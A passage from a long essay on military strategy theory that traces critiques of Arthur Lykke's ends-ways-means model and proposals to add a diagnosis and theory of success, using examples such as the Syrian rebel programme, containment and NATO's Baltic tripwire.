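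The example partly supports this reply, since the army's plan included the insurgents from the start. But the army treated them as a fixed quantity, a band of a certain size that attacks trucks. It had asked what the insurgents were doing and how many vehicles would stop them, without asking what they would do next.

The Joint Chiefs' four questions of 2019 can be used to test whether the model would have prompted that question. The army can answer those about ends, ways and means without mentioning any change in the insurgents' behaviour. The one about risk comes closest, because Lykke defined risk to include the possibility of not achieving an objective, and an enemy's response could cause that. But ends, ways and means were still in balance on the night the insurgents visited the first driver, so the model showed no risk. A planner who forgets the means will leave one of the questions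 visibly unanswered, but can overlook the enemy's next move and still answer all four.

Two writers who accept the three terms concede a similar point. Antulio Echevarria of the Army War College, whom Milevski quotes, calls Lykke's equation "little more than a starting point for planning" and holds that the presence of an adversary distinguishes a strategy from a plan. Yarger, in a later book, says that strategy, planning and policy all use ends, ways and means, and he also separates strategy from the other two mainly by the adversary. If they are right, an officer cannot tell from filling in the three terms whether he has a strategy or only a plan.

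American officers learn to think about the enemy mostly in other parts of their training. David Jablonsky, who taught at the War College, attributed the model's popularity there to students' familiarity with the five-paragraph field order and the commander's estimate. A field order opens with the situation, including enemy forces, and in an estimate the commander compares each of his options with what the enemy might do. Milevski therefore thinks that much of the criticism applies to the model's users, because Lykke assumed his readers would already have this knowledge. This defence is reasonable for a classroom of colonels but poor when budget officials or legislators use the same three terms without the training. Skill in comparing options within a battle also does not guarantee that an officer will ask what kind of war he is in, the omission Drew had pointed out in 1987.

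Gray tried a small fix, adding assumptions as a fourth item. The army could then have written down its assumption that the insurgents would keep attacking trucks, and somebody might have questioned it. Milevski notes that Gray did not build assumptions into the model itself, so they remain a reminder alongside it. This complaint differs from Jeffrey Meiser's, which is that the formula has become a crutch that stops officers from thinking creatively about ways.

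Elkus wanted strategists to make more use of gaming and computer simulation. In a war game, one officer plays the insurgents and tries to starve the town, and he may well think of targeting the drivers within an hour. In a passage that Isabelle Duyvesteyn quotes, the political scientist Richard Betts described the argument that events between policy and the outcome of a war are "too complex and unpredictable to be manipulated to a specified end". The doubt he raised applies to war games too, since the officer playing the insurgents might choose to blow up a bridge instead. But the army can gain from the exercise even if it guesses wrong. If its planners had listed the drivers as one of several possible targets, they would have had a reason to ask questions when the road went quiet and the first few drivers failed to turn up.

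## 2016 to 2020: the charge that the formula produces checklists, and the replies

The political scientist Jeffrey Meiser, in *Ends+Ways+Means=(Bad) Strategy*, accused Lykke's formula of encouraging planners to treat strategy as filling in three boxes. A planner who does this can still write a bad strategy after thinking hard about the enemy. Meiser's article appeared in *Parameters*, the War College journal that had turned Lykke down around 1981. The editor, Echevarria (2016), ran it under the heading "Are Our Strategic Models Flawed?" in *Parameters VOL. 46 NO. 4 WINTER 2016-17*.

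### How the boxes fill up

Meiser saw "some value" in the formula but thought it had become a crutch that led officers towards "viewing strategy as a problem of ends-means congruence", in which the main question is whether they have enough troops for the job. M. L. Cavanaugh, an Army strategist who agreed with him, quoted both phrases in a 2017 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Meiser (2024) later summed up his complaint in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, writing that the formula tended to turn strategic thinking into a planning exercise based on resources.

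The town council from the first section shows how this might happen. The voters give the council's staff their objective, to end the drownings, and the treasurer gives them a budget. The ends and means are almost filled in before anyone has had an idea about how to prevent drownings. Only the ways require invention, and staff in a hurry can fill them in by restating the objective and the budget.

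| Heading | What the staff write |
|---|---|
| Ends | No child drowns in the river |
| Ways | Make full use of the pool, the schools and the police to keep children safe |
| Means | The pool, two instructors, three schools, two police officers, £60,000 a year |

The staff can now move on to whether the means are sufficient. Nobody can say whether two police officers are enough until somebody has said what they will do all day, but this gap is easy to miss because the box for ways is filled in. Counting instructors also feels like serious work and gives a definite answer.

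Lykke could fairly have replied that he asked for courses of action, and "make full use of" is not one. The complaint is therefore mostly about the weak work that people can pass off as strategy by using the formula. According to the Modern War Institute's *Beyond Ends, Ways, and Means*, officers of every rank widely accept an analysis under the three headings as a sufficient answer to the question "So, what's your strategy?" The same article concedes that it sometimes is the right answer, for instance when the problem is a known humanitarian crisis. The formula works after a flood because everyone already knows that food and clean water will keep people alive, and the hard part is matching trucks to villages.

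*The Strategy Delusion*, a 2018 essay in The Strategy Bridge, traces the same fault to a different habit of speech, that of calling strategy a "highly technical set of steps." This suggests that strategy can be mapped out precisely in advance, and encourages officers to think about tasks instead of the basic logic of success.

### Training Syrian rebels, 2014 to 2015

An American plan from the years just before Meiser's article is an example of a missing link. By the summer of 2014, the jihadist group Islamic State had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. That September, President Obama announced that the United States would weaken and ultimately destroy it without sending combat troops. In Syria, the plan depended on training local rebels.

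| Heading | The plan for Syria |
|---|---|
| Ends | Defeat Islamic State |
| Ways | Bomb the group from the air while local ground forces, trained and armed by the United States, retake its territory |
| Means | Aircraft, trainers, $500 million and about 5,000 Syrian recruits a year |

Every heading has definite content, and the way is a real course of action. A year later General Lloyd Austin, who commanded American forces in the region, told senators that four or five of the trained men were still fighting.

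The table gives no reason for these men to fight Islamic State. Most Syrian rebels had taken up arms against their own president, Bashar al-Assad. The programme recruited them to fight Islamic State instead, and few wanted to join on those terms. A planner checking the means against the ways would have noticed a shortage of recruits and perhaps asked for more recruiters.

The United States then put most of its effort into Kurdish-led forces, which had their own reasons to fight the Islamic State and captured its last Syrian territory in March 2019. The description of the ways could have stayed almost the same, even though the reason for expecting them to work had changed, because the ends–ways–means formula has no place to record that reason.

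This does not show that the formula caused the mistake. American officials knew what the rebels wanted, or they would not have needed to ask the rebels for a promise. They probably went ahead because Obama had ruled out ground combat and because Turkey, an ally, objected to arming the Kurds. An official under those pressures could have written a bad explanation in a fourth box as easily as he left the explanation out.

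### The exchange in *Parameters*, spring 2017

Meiser recalls that his article drew personal attacks and expressions of "profound disappointment" and "alarm", and that former colleagues compared it to *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a 1971 manual that includes instructions for making explosives. The journal's next issue, *Parameters* 47, no. 1 (Spring 2017), carried "A Dialogue on Strategy" between Gregory Miller, Chris Rogers, Francis Park, William Owen and Meiser (Echevarria 2017).

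Scott Harr, an Army officer who defended the Lykke model in The Strategy Bridge in 2020, cited a statement from the dialogue that professors of strategy do not teach a "single definition as the right answer". If so, a graduate who knows only ends, ways and means has forgotten much of the course. This is a good answer about teaching, but it is less helpful in an office where a reviewer who remembers only those three terms decides whether a draft goes forward.

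That summer, in *Modern Errors in Discussions on Strategy*, Owen (2017) started from Clausewitz's definition and described strategy as the bridge between the outcome of engagements and the political objects of the war. A list of resources can't pass for a strategy under this definition because it contains no engagements. Owen therefore avoids the problem Meiser identified without adopting his remedy, which was to define strategy as a theory of success. However, Owen's definition is of little use to a government that wants a strategy for trade or public health.

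### Cavanaugh's four objections

Cavanaugh began by recalling that he had once shown a draft strategy to a senior officer, who looked disappointed and told him, "We need to more clearly explain our ends, ways, means analysis." Cavanaugh added the formula because the officer outranked him.

He thought the model was too formulaic, that its ends never really end, that it neglects the adversary, and that American strategy has done poorly since the armed forces adopted it. Elkus and Milevski had developed the objection about the adversary at greater length. The other three vary in strength.

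Cavanaugh's case against formulas rests on a contrast between planning and strategy. A staff officer can work out that getting a tank to Timbuktu takes five hundred gallons of fuel, because the relation between gallons and miles is known and stays the same whoever drives the tank. Nobody can work out in the same way how many rifles produce a sense of security, and more rifles sometimes produce less of it. Cavanaugh accepts that the model suits work like the fuel calculation, as a check on whether the means can achieve the end. The Modern War Institute's later article, which uses a humanitarian crisis as its example, makes nearly the same distinction.

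The claim that ends do not end is weaker. Cavanaugh points out that the United States met its objectives in the Second World War and still has troops in Germany and Japan, and that commanders kept announcing the "decisive" year in Afghanistan. But in Lykke's model an end is a purpose, and a purpose need not have a finishing date. The council will want its children to swim for as long as the town has children. Cavanaugh has a point about officers who hear "end" and start looking for an exit, and about the static image of a stool. A country that has met one objective needs to set the next, and the drawing does not show how.

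Cavanaugh's last objection is historical. He cites the historian Richard Kohn, who wrote in 2009 of a "withering of strategy as a central focus for the armed forces" since the Cold War. Kohn listed the incomplete result of the Gulf War, the withdrawal from Somalia, and the long guerrilla wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Cavanaugh admits that "correlation is not causation" but finds the coincidence curious.

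He also suggests that the model lasted because armies prefer to plan for certainty, so they get strategy out of the way quickly and turn to supply. If he is right, the habit came before Lykke's formula, and officers would have found some other form to fill in without it.

### The War College replies

Jacqueline Whitt, a professor at the War College, replied in its online journal, War Room, that the terms ends, ways and means were sound. But she agreed that the stool and the equation are flawed metaphors, and that a leader who relies on them too heavily will write a weaker strategy. She also accepted that the terms leave out the adversary, the environment and adaptation to the unexpected.

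Whitt's main argument was that bad strategy comes from writers who don't take the formula's distinctions seriously, rather than from the formula itself, as Meiser had argued. Strategists who fail to keep the terms apart, she wrote, mistake means for ends and produce a list of desirable outcomes next to a list of resources, without the causal mechanism that a way ought to supply. She found this problem in recent National Security Strategies.

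Other people's use of the model gives her some support. In *The 2015 National Security Strategy*, the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts work for Congress, asked whether that year's document qualified as a true strategy "in terms of linking ends (objectives), means (resources), ways (activities)". A pair of lists fails that test. But the analysts had to supply the word "linking", because Lykke wrote plus signs. An officer taught to look for links will reject the lists, while one who remembers only the sum may accept them, and both can say that they are applying the model.

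Whitt also noted that definitions the critics prefer contain the same terms. The political scientist Barry Posen calls grand strategy a state's theory about how to produce security for itself. Security is an end, producing it requires ways, and a state can hardly work out how to produce it without considering its means. This shows that the vocabulary is hard to avoid, but not that it is enough, since a theory requires a reason and none of Lykke's three terms does.

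Whitt suggested that students play with the image of the stool. They could ask whether it stands on concrete or in a muddy field, what happens if a leg wobbles, and whether risk is a shim that steadies the stool or the empty space under a short leg. She also applied ends, ways and means to Cavanaugh's comparison of strategy to a mountain marathon in which the runners may attack one another. She asked whether the runner wants to win or only to beat one rival, whether she has enough water, and whether she should start fast. A good teacher could fill an interesting hour with these questions. But the teacher supplies the muddy field, so the exercise is better evidence for good teaching than for the model.

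Whitt was right about the historical charge. She summarised Cavanaugh as reasoning that an army needs good war colleges to be good at strategy, that the US Army is bad at strategy, and that its War College must therefore be bad. The conclusion does not follow, because the army could be bad at strategy for many other reasons. She named service cultures, domestic politics, civil-military relations, the international system, and the difficulty of the task. But her summary covers only his fourth objection. His arguments about equations and adversaries do not depend on how America's wars since 1989 turned out.

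She also said that the college at Carlisle no longer assigned Lykke's article, had published Meiser's, and taught a test of suitability, acceptability, feasibility and risk. It now defined strategy as the alignment of ends, also called aims or objectives, with ways and means, "informed by risk", "to attain goals". Whitt thought "alignment" differed significantly from "balancing". The new definition is an improvement, mainly because "to attain goals" adds the success that Webb found missing from the stool. The wording is still odd, since ends are already aims and objectives, and it is unclear what else the goals could be.

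In the podcast with Lykke and colleagues, Mark Duckenfield, who chaired the college's strategy department, said he saw uneven three-legged stools in offices all over the department, gifts from students to their instructors. He doubted that anyone graduated without knowing about the stool. Whitt's essay describes what the college teaches, but the stools are probably better evidence of what people remember ten years later. The journal's editors have since republished Whitt's 2017 article for a new class of students, noting that the model might not be perfect but is still useful.

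### Ends as a variable

In 2018, Richard Berkebile made the more technical objection that ends cannot be treated as a variable independent of ways and means. In a formula such as length times width, either quantity can change while the other stays the same. Ends are different because what a strategy achieves depends on its ways and means.

Suppose, for example, that the council has two swimming instructors and each can teach 100 children a year. If the council raises its target from 200 children to 500, Lykke's sum goes up, but about 200 children will still learn to swim.

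A more accurate formula would put the result on one side and everything that produces it on the other:

R = f(W, M, C)

R is the result, W and M are the ways and means, and C is the circumstances, including whatever an opponent does. The relation between them is f, which in the town is the rule that one instructor teaches 100 children. Most of what a strategist knows is about f. In war nobody has a reliable version of f, which is why Cavanaugh could calculate fuel but not security.

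Lykke could reply that "ends" meant what the strategist intends, and that a planner does set an intention before choosing how to pursue it. That answers part of the objection, but his formula still has no term for the result. Even intentions are not fully independent, since a sensible council that discovers it can teach only 200 children will reconsider its promise of 500.

### Defences of the model

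Lykke defended the model modestly, as a first attempt that others were welcome to improve. By his own account, he gave students two days to prepare a strategy and told them to do better than the Pentagon's published one, which he thought they could do because they had no rivalry between the services to contend with. He said he cared about what they thought. One seminar thanked him with a stool whose seat was half a circle, and he worked out that they were calling him a half-assed strategist. These students were not filling in boxes obediently, but they had Lykke to push them, and most of the officers who later used his formula in staff papers had nobody to do that.

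Milevski, who faults the model for leaving out the opponent, gives a reason to take its attention to resources seriously. In an article for Military Strategy Magazine, he asks which of the three elements best allows a strategist to predict the effect of his actions. He divides that effect into two steps. Force first limits what the enemy can physically do, and the enemy's government may then change its policy. The second step is very hard to predict, so he looks for predictability in the first.

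Milevski argues that ends do not provide predictability, because they only express the effect that the strategist wants. Yarger had argued that choosing the right objectives matters most, giving deterring war and promoting regional stability as examples. Milevski replies that no army can achieve either directly, since both depend on how other governments behave. Ways provide some predictability, but only if they defeat an opponent who is trying to defeat them. Means form "the real bedrock", because they set physical limits. Aircraft can destroy things on the ground or carry supplies, but they cannot take control of a city, whatever their commander intends.

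This supports a planner who starts by asking what he has. It gives less support to one who counts trucks and money, because Milevski prefers power to Lykke's resources and uses "means" here for land, sea and air power, each with its own strengths and limits. The means he treats as bedrock are also a better guide to what a strategy cannot do than to what it will achieve. The council can work out from the size of its pool that it cannot teach 5,000 children this year, but not whether drownings will fall. Similarly, Milevski notes that the destruction of the Iraqi army in 2003 left a much more troubled aftermath than the destruction of the German army in 1944–45, although both count as the same military end.

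Harr's defence in The Strategy Bridge goes back to the thirteenth century. He finds the three terms in the account of human choice that Thomas Aquinas, the medieval philosopher and theologian, gave in his *Summa Theologica*:

1. The mind forms the intention to reach some end.
2. It judges whether the end is achievable.
3. It deliberates over the ways to reach it and considers alternatives.
4. It decides on the best means.
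5. It sets the person to act.

Harr concludes that Lykke's model reflects how people naturally make decisions, and should therefore outlast changes in warfare. He worries that teaching officers many definitions of strategy leaves them without a usable one when they badly need it. He thinks the rival idea of strategy as a theory of success owes too much to postmodernism, which he describes as the view that each person determines their own truth. As a compromise, he defines strategy as "a theory of successful decision-making in a given environment".

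The practical worry is reasonable, and it is close to Lykke's reason for wanting a definition in 1976. The appeal to Aquinas proves less than Harr wants. If everyone who chooses anything goes through these steps, the people who planned the failed programme in Syria did too, so the steps cannot separate good strategies from bad ones. The meaning of "means" has also shifted again. For Aquinas it covers whatever serves the end, usually an action, so his fourth step is closer to choosing a way than to drawing up a budget.

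Harr's charge of postmodernism seems mistaken, because a theory that certain actions will cause a certain result can turn out to be false, whatever its author feels about it. If a planner writes that Syrian rebels will fight Islamic State because it threatens their villages, others can check the claim. "Ways: support local partners" gives them much less to check. Harr's compromise has a further problem, because a government can decide carefully, on the best information available, and still lose.

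### Whether the formula causes bad strategy

Weak American strategies and the three terms have coexisted for decades, but Meiser and Cavanaugh go further and blame the formula for the weakness. The chronology counts against this claim. The admirals who told Lykke's students that maritime strategy meant 600 ships were confusing strategy with resources before he had defined his terms. The Vietnam War ended the year before he arrived at Carlisle. The formula was partly a response to officers who thought only about means, so it cannot be the origin of that habit, although it may have failed to correct it.

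The Heritage Foundation's *On Strategy and Strategic Planning* blames routine rather than the formula, arguing that documents Congress requires, such as the National Security Strategy, have become "merely periodic bureaucratic exercises". It recommends a return to the long-range planning of the Cold War, and it defines strategy by ends, ways and means without suggesting that the terms are at fault. The requirement for a regular National Security Strategy dates from 1986 and Lykke's article from 1989. Comparing strategies from before and after therefore cannot separate the effects of these two changes from each other or from those of the end of the Cold War.

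Lost wars are also a poor measure of strategy. Miller, one of the participants in the 2017 dialogue, wrote three years later that "failure does not mean a strategy was bad", because events that its designer could not foresee may overtake a good one. A bad strategy can also succeed, as the Falklands campaign suggests. To blame the formula, a critic would have to show that it made strategies worse, judged by what the strategists could have known. Webb traced the model's spread in far more detail than anyone else and concluded that its inherent flaws make it problematic for what the US military needs from strategy now and in future, but he did not try to show that it had made strategies worse either.

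The critics do have evidence about what reviewers accept. Cavanaugh's senior officer wanted the three headings in the draft, and the Modern War Institute's later article describes a general belief that supplying them is enough. If that belief is as common as the article claims, it removes a reason to do the harder work, and some strategies will be worse for it, though it is unknown how many or by how much. Cavanaugh's story offers little evidence on this point, as Whitt noticed, because he never says what was in the strategy that the officer sent back.

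The Army War College at Carlisle could test this fairly easily. It could give the same crisis to a dozen seminars of about sixteen officers each, ask half of them for ends, ways and means, and ask the other half to explain why their actions should work. Judges who didn't know which instructions each seminar had received would then mark the papers. If the seminars given the formula more often forgot to ask why local partners would fight, Meiser would have the evidence his argument lacks. If both groups forgot equally often, the routine Heritage describes would be a more likely cause.

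## 2018 to 2026: adding a diagnosis and a theory of success

Critics of Lykke's formula wanted strategists to write down a diagnosis and a theory of success, which the formula leaves out. A diagnosis explains what is causing the problem, and it comes before anyone chooses the ends. A theory of success explains why the chosen ways should achieve those ends. Some writers call it a theory of victory, a term AI safety writers have since borrowed. Meiser had already defined strategy as a theory of success in his original critique of the formula, but most attempts to turn the two ideas into working methods came after 2018.

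### Rumelt's diagnosis

The usual source for the diagnosis is Richard Rumelt, an American professor of business strategy, and his 2011 book *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy*. In an article of the same year, McKinsey Quarterly's *The perils of bad strategy*, he divides a good strategy into three parts:

1. A diagnosis explains the challenge and picks out the few aspects of the situation that matter most.
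2. A guiding policy is the overall approach to overcoming the obstacles in the diagnosis.
3. Coherent actions are coordinated steps that carry out the policy.

Rumelt's example of a missing diagnosis is International Harvester, an American maker of trucks and farm machinery. In 1979 its planners forecast that its share of the farm-equipment market would rise from 16 to 20 per cent, and proposed to strengthen the dealers and cut manufacturing costs. The company's profit margin had long been about half its competitors', but the planners did not mention its grossly inefficient factories or its labour relations, which were the worst in American industry. After a six-month strike the company began to collapse, and it sold the farm-equipment business. A reviewer using Lykke's three headings would have found an objective and courses of action in the plan, but nothing in the headings would have led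 him to examine the factories.

The town council skipped the same step when it went straight from the goal of ending the drownings to teaching swimming. Suppose its staff now read the reports on the past ten summers and find that most of the drowned children could already swim, and that nearly all of them got into trouble at one bend, where the current pulls under the bank. A fence at the bend then looks like a much better choice than lessons.

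Rumelt is less convincing about what a good diagnosis looks like. His model case is the chip company Nvidia in the 1990s, whose diagnosis he gives as "We are losing the performance race." Any company behind the leader could have written that. The insight was in the guiding policy of releasing a new chip every six months when the rest of the industry took eighteen. He also picked a company he knew had won, and he concedes that good strategy usually looks obvious in retrospect.

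### Hoffman's missing element

In *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy* (2020), Frank Hoffman, a researcher at the National Defense University, proposed linking ways to ends with an explicit hypothesis about cause and effect. He found no such hypothesis in Liddell Hart's definition of strategy or in the work of the historian John Lewis Gaddis. He also admitted that he had left it out of his own 2014 list of the fundamentals of strategy, which stressed the coherence of ends, ways and means.

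In Hoffman's account, a planning team starts from one unifying idea and turns it into actions. He lists nine mechanisms by which an action can work, including persuading, offering incentives, strengthening a friend, threatening and destroying. In his worked example, the United States aims to deter Russia and stabilise Ukraine by persuading its European allies to raise the readiness of their forces, threatening Russia's energy exports, training Ukrainian troops and negotiating over missile defence. Hoffman calls these actions an implicit theory of success and wants the team to make it explicit, but does not do so himself. He does not explain why the pressure would make Russia's leaders hold back instead of attacking before Ukraine grew stronger.

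Hoffman prefers "success" to "victory" because national strategies rarely aim only to defeat an enemy. In 1991 the United States had a sound theory of victory for driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, but it was at war with Iraq again twelve years later. He also thinks that Meiser puts too much weight on ways, since they still need resources.

### Containment as an if-then chain

The American strategy of containing the Soviet Union after 1945 fits easily under Lykke's headings.

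| Heading | Containment in the late 1940s |
|---|---|
| Ends | Stop the Soviet Union from extending its power, without a third world war |
| Ways | Help Western Europe rebuild, form alliances, station troops abroad and threaten retaliation |
| Means | About $13 billion in aid, American and allied forces, and atomic bombs |

An official could use the table to check whether the money and troops were sufficient, but it gives no reason to think that holding the line would ever be enough. The same table would suit a government that expected a Soviet invasion within five years or one that expected the contest to last forever.

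George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, gave the reason in his "Long Telegram" of February 1946, whose diagnosis Carr (2024) quotes in *Strategy as Problem-Solving*. Kennan wrote that the Soviet Union, unlike Hitler's Germany, did not take reckless risks, and that it was much weaker than the Western world as a whole, so its success would depend on how united and firm the West was. Steve Heffington, a colonel who teaches at the National War College, adds in an essay for the Modern War Institute that Kennan worked out which regions of the world could produce serious military power. Kennan expected the West to prevail in the long run if it kept those regions and avoided being attacked or undermined.

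Kennan did not set out his reasoning as a table. The links below are a reconstruction.

| If | Then | Because | Could anyone check it early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aid revives Western Europe's economies | Communist parties there will not win power | They draw support from hunger and poverty | Yes, from output and elections within about four years |
| The West stands firm where the Soviet Union pushes | Soviet leaders will back down | They are cautious and know they are weaker | Yes, crisis by crisis. In 1949 they lifted their blockade of West Berlin |
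| The West keeps the main industrial regions | It will stay stronger than the Soviet Union | Those regions can produce modern armed forces | Partly, from yearly figures, though Soviet ones were unreliable |
| The West blocks Soviet expansion for long enough | Soviet power will decay or soften | The system has deep faults of its own | No, it took about forty years |

Officials could check early whether containment was keeping the Soviet Union where it was, but they had to take on trust that it would end the contest. In 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, an American official had good evidence that containment was holding in Europe and almost none that it would ever end the contest. The early checks were still valuable. If communist parties had won power in France and Italy despite the aid, Washington would have known within a few years that something was wrong with the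 diagnosis.

The chain also helps with a dispute about Vietnam. In *The Problem with Strategy as Problem-Solving*, Gaspard and Smith (2025) hold containment partly responsible for the Vietnam War. Carr (2025) points out in his reply, *Strategy for a Complex Age*, that Kennan was an outspoken critic of the war. The chain gave no reason to fight in Vietnam, which was not an industrial region, even though the stated end of stopping the spread of Soviet power seemed to cover it. Supporters of the war relied on a different link, that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow. When South Vietnam fell in 1975, Laos and Cambodia did too, but Thailand did not.

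According to Heffington, Kennan's theory stayed at the core of American policy until 1991, even though the strategies changed repeatedly. This is true of a loose version of the theory, in which the West holds on until the Soviet system fails, but a version that fits so many different strategies does not rule out much.

### Jakobsen's test for causal claims

Kennan made one claim about what the Soviet Union would do and another about why the Western response would work. In *Causal Theories of Threat and Success* (2022), Peter Viggo Jakobsen of the Royal Danish Defence Academy treats these as two theories and puts both in the form "if we do X, then Y will happen, because of Z." He wants strategists to state their assumptions as well, then check whether the argument is consistent and whether past cases support it.

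He applies the method to NATO's 2016 decision to send about 5,000 troops to Poland and the Baltic states. This was a tripwire force, too small to stop an invasion but large enough that an attack on it would bring in the rest of the alliance. Critics wanted seven brigades, about 35,000 troops, because a study by the research group RAND had found that Russia could overrun the Baltic states in less than 60 hours.

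| | Russia wants to expand | Russia fears losing influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory of threat** | High risk of attack if a cheap gain is available | Low risk if NATO stops expanding eastwards |
| **Theory of success** | If NATO can deny a quick win, Russia will not attack, because the costs would exceed the gains | If NATO shows that it would fight and stops expanding, Russia will not attack, because it uses force mainly to prevent losses |
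| **Forces** | Seven brigades | A tripwire |
| **Evidence** | Russia used force in Georgia, Ukraine and Syria when it expected quick success | Russia used force in Georgia, Ukraine and Syria to keep its influence |

Both columns pass Jakobsen's checks and rely on the same three wars. His method shows that the two sides disagree about Russian intentions, but it can't settle the disagreement. NATO compromised by backing the tripwire with a reaction force of 20,000. Jakobsen attributes the compromise to politics and cost, since Poland and the Baltic states wanted a large force and most other members did not want to pay for one.

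He adds seven questions for testing a causal claim: whether the influence runs in the expected direction, how often the two things occur together, what steps connect them, whether the connection is plausible, whether something else caused both, how strong the effect is, and whether the cause came first. He uses the question about steps to test the argument that NATO's expansion caused Russia's use of force in Ukraine in 2014. That argument requires that Russia had to act then to stop Ukraine from joining, and he finds that membership was not imminent. He thinks the argument may better explain the 2022 invasion, because closer ties between Ukraine and the West had by then given Russia a reason to strike before it was too late, a possibility that Hoffman's example had left out.

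Jakobsen warns strategists never to predict beyond the direct effects of an action, because later effects are too uncertain. By that rule, Kennan should not have relied on Soviet decay. The rule makes sense for a general choosing targets, but a government with a long-term aim must rely on long chains of cause and effect, though it can at least mark which links are guesses.

### Miller's six criteria

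Many analysts call containment a good strategy because the West won the Cold War. In *Evaluating Strategies*, Miller (2020) objects that a different strategy might have ended it earlier or with fewer deaths. Strategists also need to judge a strategy before they know its outcome, so he proposes six criteria for doing so. The verdicts on containment as it stood around 1948 are not Miller's.

| Criterion | What to ask | Containment around 1948 |
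|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Do the ways suit the ends, and do the means support them? | Doubtful, since American forces had shrunk while commitments grew |
| Aware | Does it account for the environment and other actors' responses? | Strong, since it began from how Soviet leaders behaved |
| Candid | Does it face the risks, including those of doing nothing and of sudden success? | Weak on sudden success |
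| Parsimonious | Does it rest on few assumptions, and state them? | Few assumptions, but a great deal depended on Soviet decay |
| Elegant | Can leaders understand it and subordinates carry it out? | Easy to grasp, but unclear about where it applied |
| Creative | Is it unexpected, and can it change? | Adaptable, since presidents of both parties kept it in some form |

The question about sudden success is the most original. Miller notes that nobody had a plan for the collapse of the Soviet Union. He also suggests working out what the strategy would be if an assumption were false. If Soviet leaders had been reckless instead of cautious, for example, the United States would have needed much larger forces, which is close to what NSC-68 recommended in 1950.

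Miller claims that a strategy that meets more of the criteria is more likely to succeed, but he offers no evidence. He admits that the criteria can conflict, since adding alternatives makes a strategy more adaptable but harder to understand. He gives little attention to cause and effect, discussing it mainly under balance, as the familiar question of whether the ways are suitable.

### Meiser's method, step by step

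Meiser went further in 2024 with a method that starts from the challenge instead of from goals. He argues that goals without a link to real challenges are usually vague, as in most National Security Strategies.

To set out the theory of the challenge, the strategist draws a diagram that runs from root causes through more immediate causes to the challenge and then to its harmful effects. Meiser insists on a diagram because people who use only words can hint at a cause without committing themselves to it.

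To form a theory of success, the strategist chooses where in the diagram to intervene and explains which actions will achieve which goals, and why. The council could intervene at any of five points.

| Where to intervene | What is happening in the town | What the council could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Children have nowhere else to cool off | Open a cheap outdoor pool |
| Link between causes | The riverside path leads them to the bend | Move the path |
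| Immediate cause | They jump in where the current is strongest | Fence the bend |
| The challenge itself | Children get into trouble in the water | Post lifeguards |
| Harmful effects | Some of them stop breathing | Teach resuscitation |

Acting on a root cause can have large effects, but root causes are hard to change. Meiser contrasts the Marshall Plan, the American aid to Western Europe, with the invasion of Iraq, which some supporters saw as a way to remove the political causes of terrorism. Acting on the challenge itself is more predictable but gives less leverage.

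The strategist then works out a theory of failure, a theory of how the plan could go wrong because an action has less effect than expected or a different one. If the council fences the bend, children may start swimming at the weir, so the council can count swimmers there in June and have a lifeguard ready to send.

Meiser's example is the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. In his account, the Biden administration expected that leaving quickly would keep American casualties low without immediately destabilising the country. He thinks officials might have slowed the withdrawal or given the Afghan forces more support if they had considered a rapid collapse. But American intelligence agencies warned that summer that the government could fall within months. Officials already had the information for a theory of failure, and they mostly lacked an agreed response if it started to come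 true.

He goes too far in claiming that risk almost always comes from misunderstanding causes and not from a mismatch of goals and resources. Japan's leaders in 1941 knew they were short of resources and went to war anyway. He is also wrong that a strategist can begin with a challenge and no goal. The drownings are a problem only because the townspeople want their children to live, so the diagnosis already includes an end.

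### When causes keep changing

All these methods assume that a cause will have roughly the effect it had before. Carr doubts this for the problems that most need a strategy. He distinguishes clear problems, such as baking a cake, and complicated ones, such as building a space station, from complex ones, such as competing with another great power, where the actors adapt and a small action may have no effect or a large one. He thinks fixed goals don't help with complex problems, so the strategist's main job is diagnosis, which should be revised by trying things and watching the response. In *Strategy is About Solving Core Problems*, Carr (2024) wrote that Australia had built that year's National Defence Strategy around a small number of specific problems.

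Gaspard and Smith object that looking for a solution narrows a strategist's view from the start. In Afghanistan, removing al-Qaeda and the Taliban created problems that seemed to need new solutions, until the United States was trying to build a democracy with little regard for how Afghans governed themselves. They want strategists to put more effort into framing, or asking why people behave as they do before asking how to stop them. Carr agrees that framing matters but replies that strategists find out whether a frame is right only by acting on it.

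Iain King, a former British diplomat, offers a procedure for this in an article for the Modern War Institute. Officials pick a problem, let several people try different responses, use the results in the next round, and expand whatever works. Development agencies and businesses already use this method, called problem-driven iterative adaptation. King finds the same pattern in the Allied armies of the First World War, which by 1918 had learned to combine infantry with other arms, though he notes that millions died in the process. The method suits problems where a trial can safely fail, such as the council trying a fence for one summer, but not nuclear deterrence.

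### Whether the new box is any better

Meiser reports being told that "theory of success" has itself become a meaningless buzzword in defence planning. An officer who could fill in the ways with "make full use of the police" can also fill in the theory of success with "because this will build a culture of safety".

Even a serious theory of success can be empty, because no result would count against it. Hoffman credits the Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy with an explicit theory of success, and quotes its claim that a more lethal and innovative force, together with strong allies, will preserve favourable balances of power. If the balance in Asia then got worse, a defender could always reply that the force was not yet lethal enough or the allies not strong enough.

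Heffington gives a more specific example, in which Chinese aircraft enter Taiwan's air defence zone in large numbers and the United States responds by sending an aircraft carrier and its escorts through the Taiwan Strait. The theory is that Beijing will recognise American resolve, which will make later American threats more credible and an attack on Taiwan less likely. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, he tells strategists to ask how China responded to earlier voyages and what information would change their minds. If a strategy rests on three or four such assumptions, intelligence agencies and scholars can look for evidence about each.

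The Taiwan theory is still hard to refute, because a year without an invasion would fit both the theory and a China that never intended to invade. A planner could choose a quicker test, such as whether the flights decrease, but Beijing might increase them to save face while privately becoming more cautious. A reviewer can at least reject the worst theories by asking what the writer expects to see within a year and what result would make them abandon the plan.

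Governments have reasons to prefer vagueness. A minister who publishes a refutable theory gives critics a way to show he was wrong, and may also tell the enemy which assumption to attack. If the army that fed the town by road had announced that its plan depended on 100 local drivers, the insurgents would have found them sooner. Secrecy protects the assumptions, but Miller points out that it also excludes outside analysts who might have spotted a mistake.

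### A replacement or a fourth element

The proposals differ on what to do with Lykke's three terms. Hoffman wants to repair the model, and Jakobsen adds his if-then tests to a version that already includes assumptions and risk. Meiser replaces the formula with three theories. Carr places all the problem-based writers in one emerging school and leaves open how that school can keep the strengths of the older approach, such as its emphasis on goals and long-term planning.

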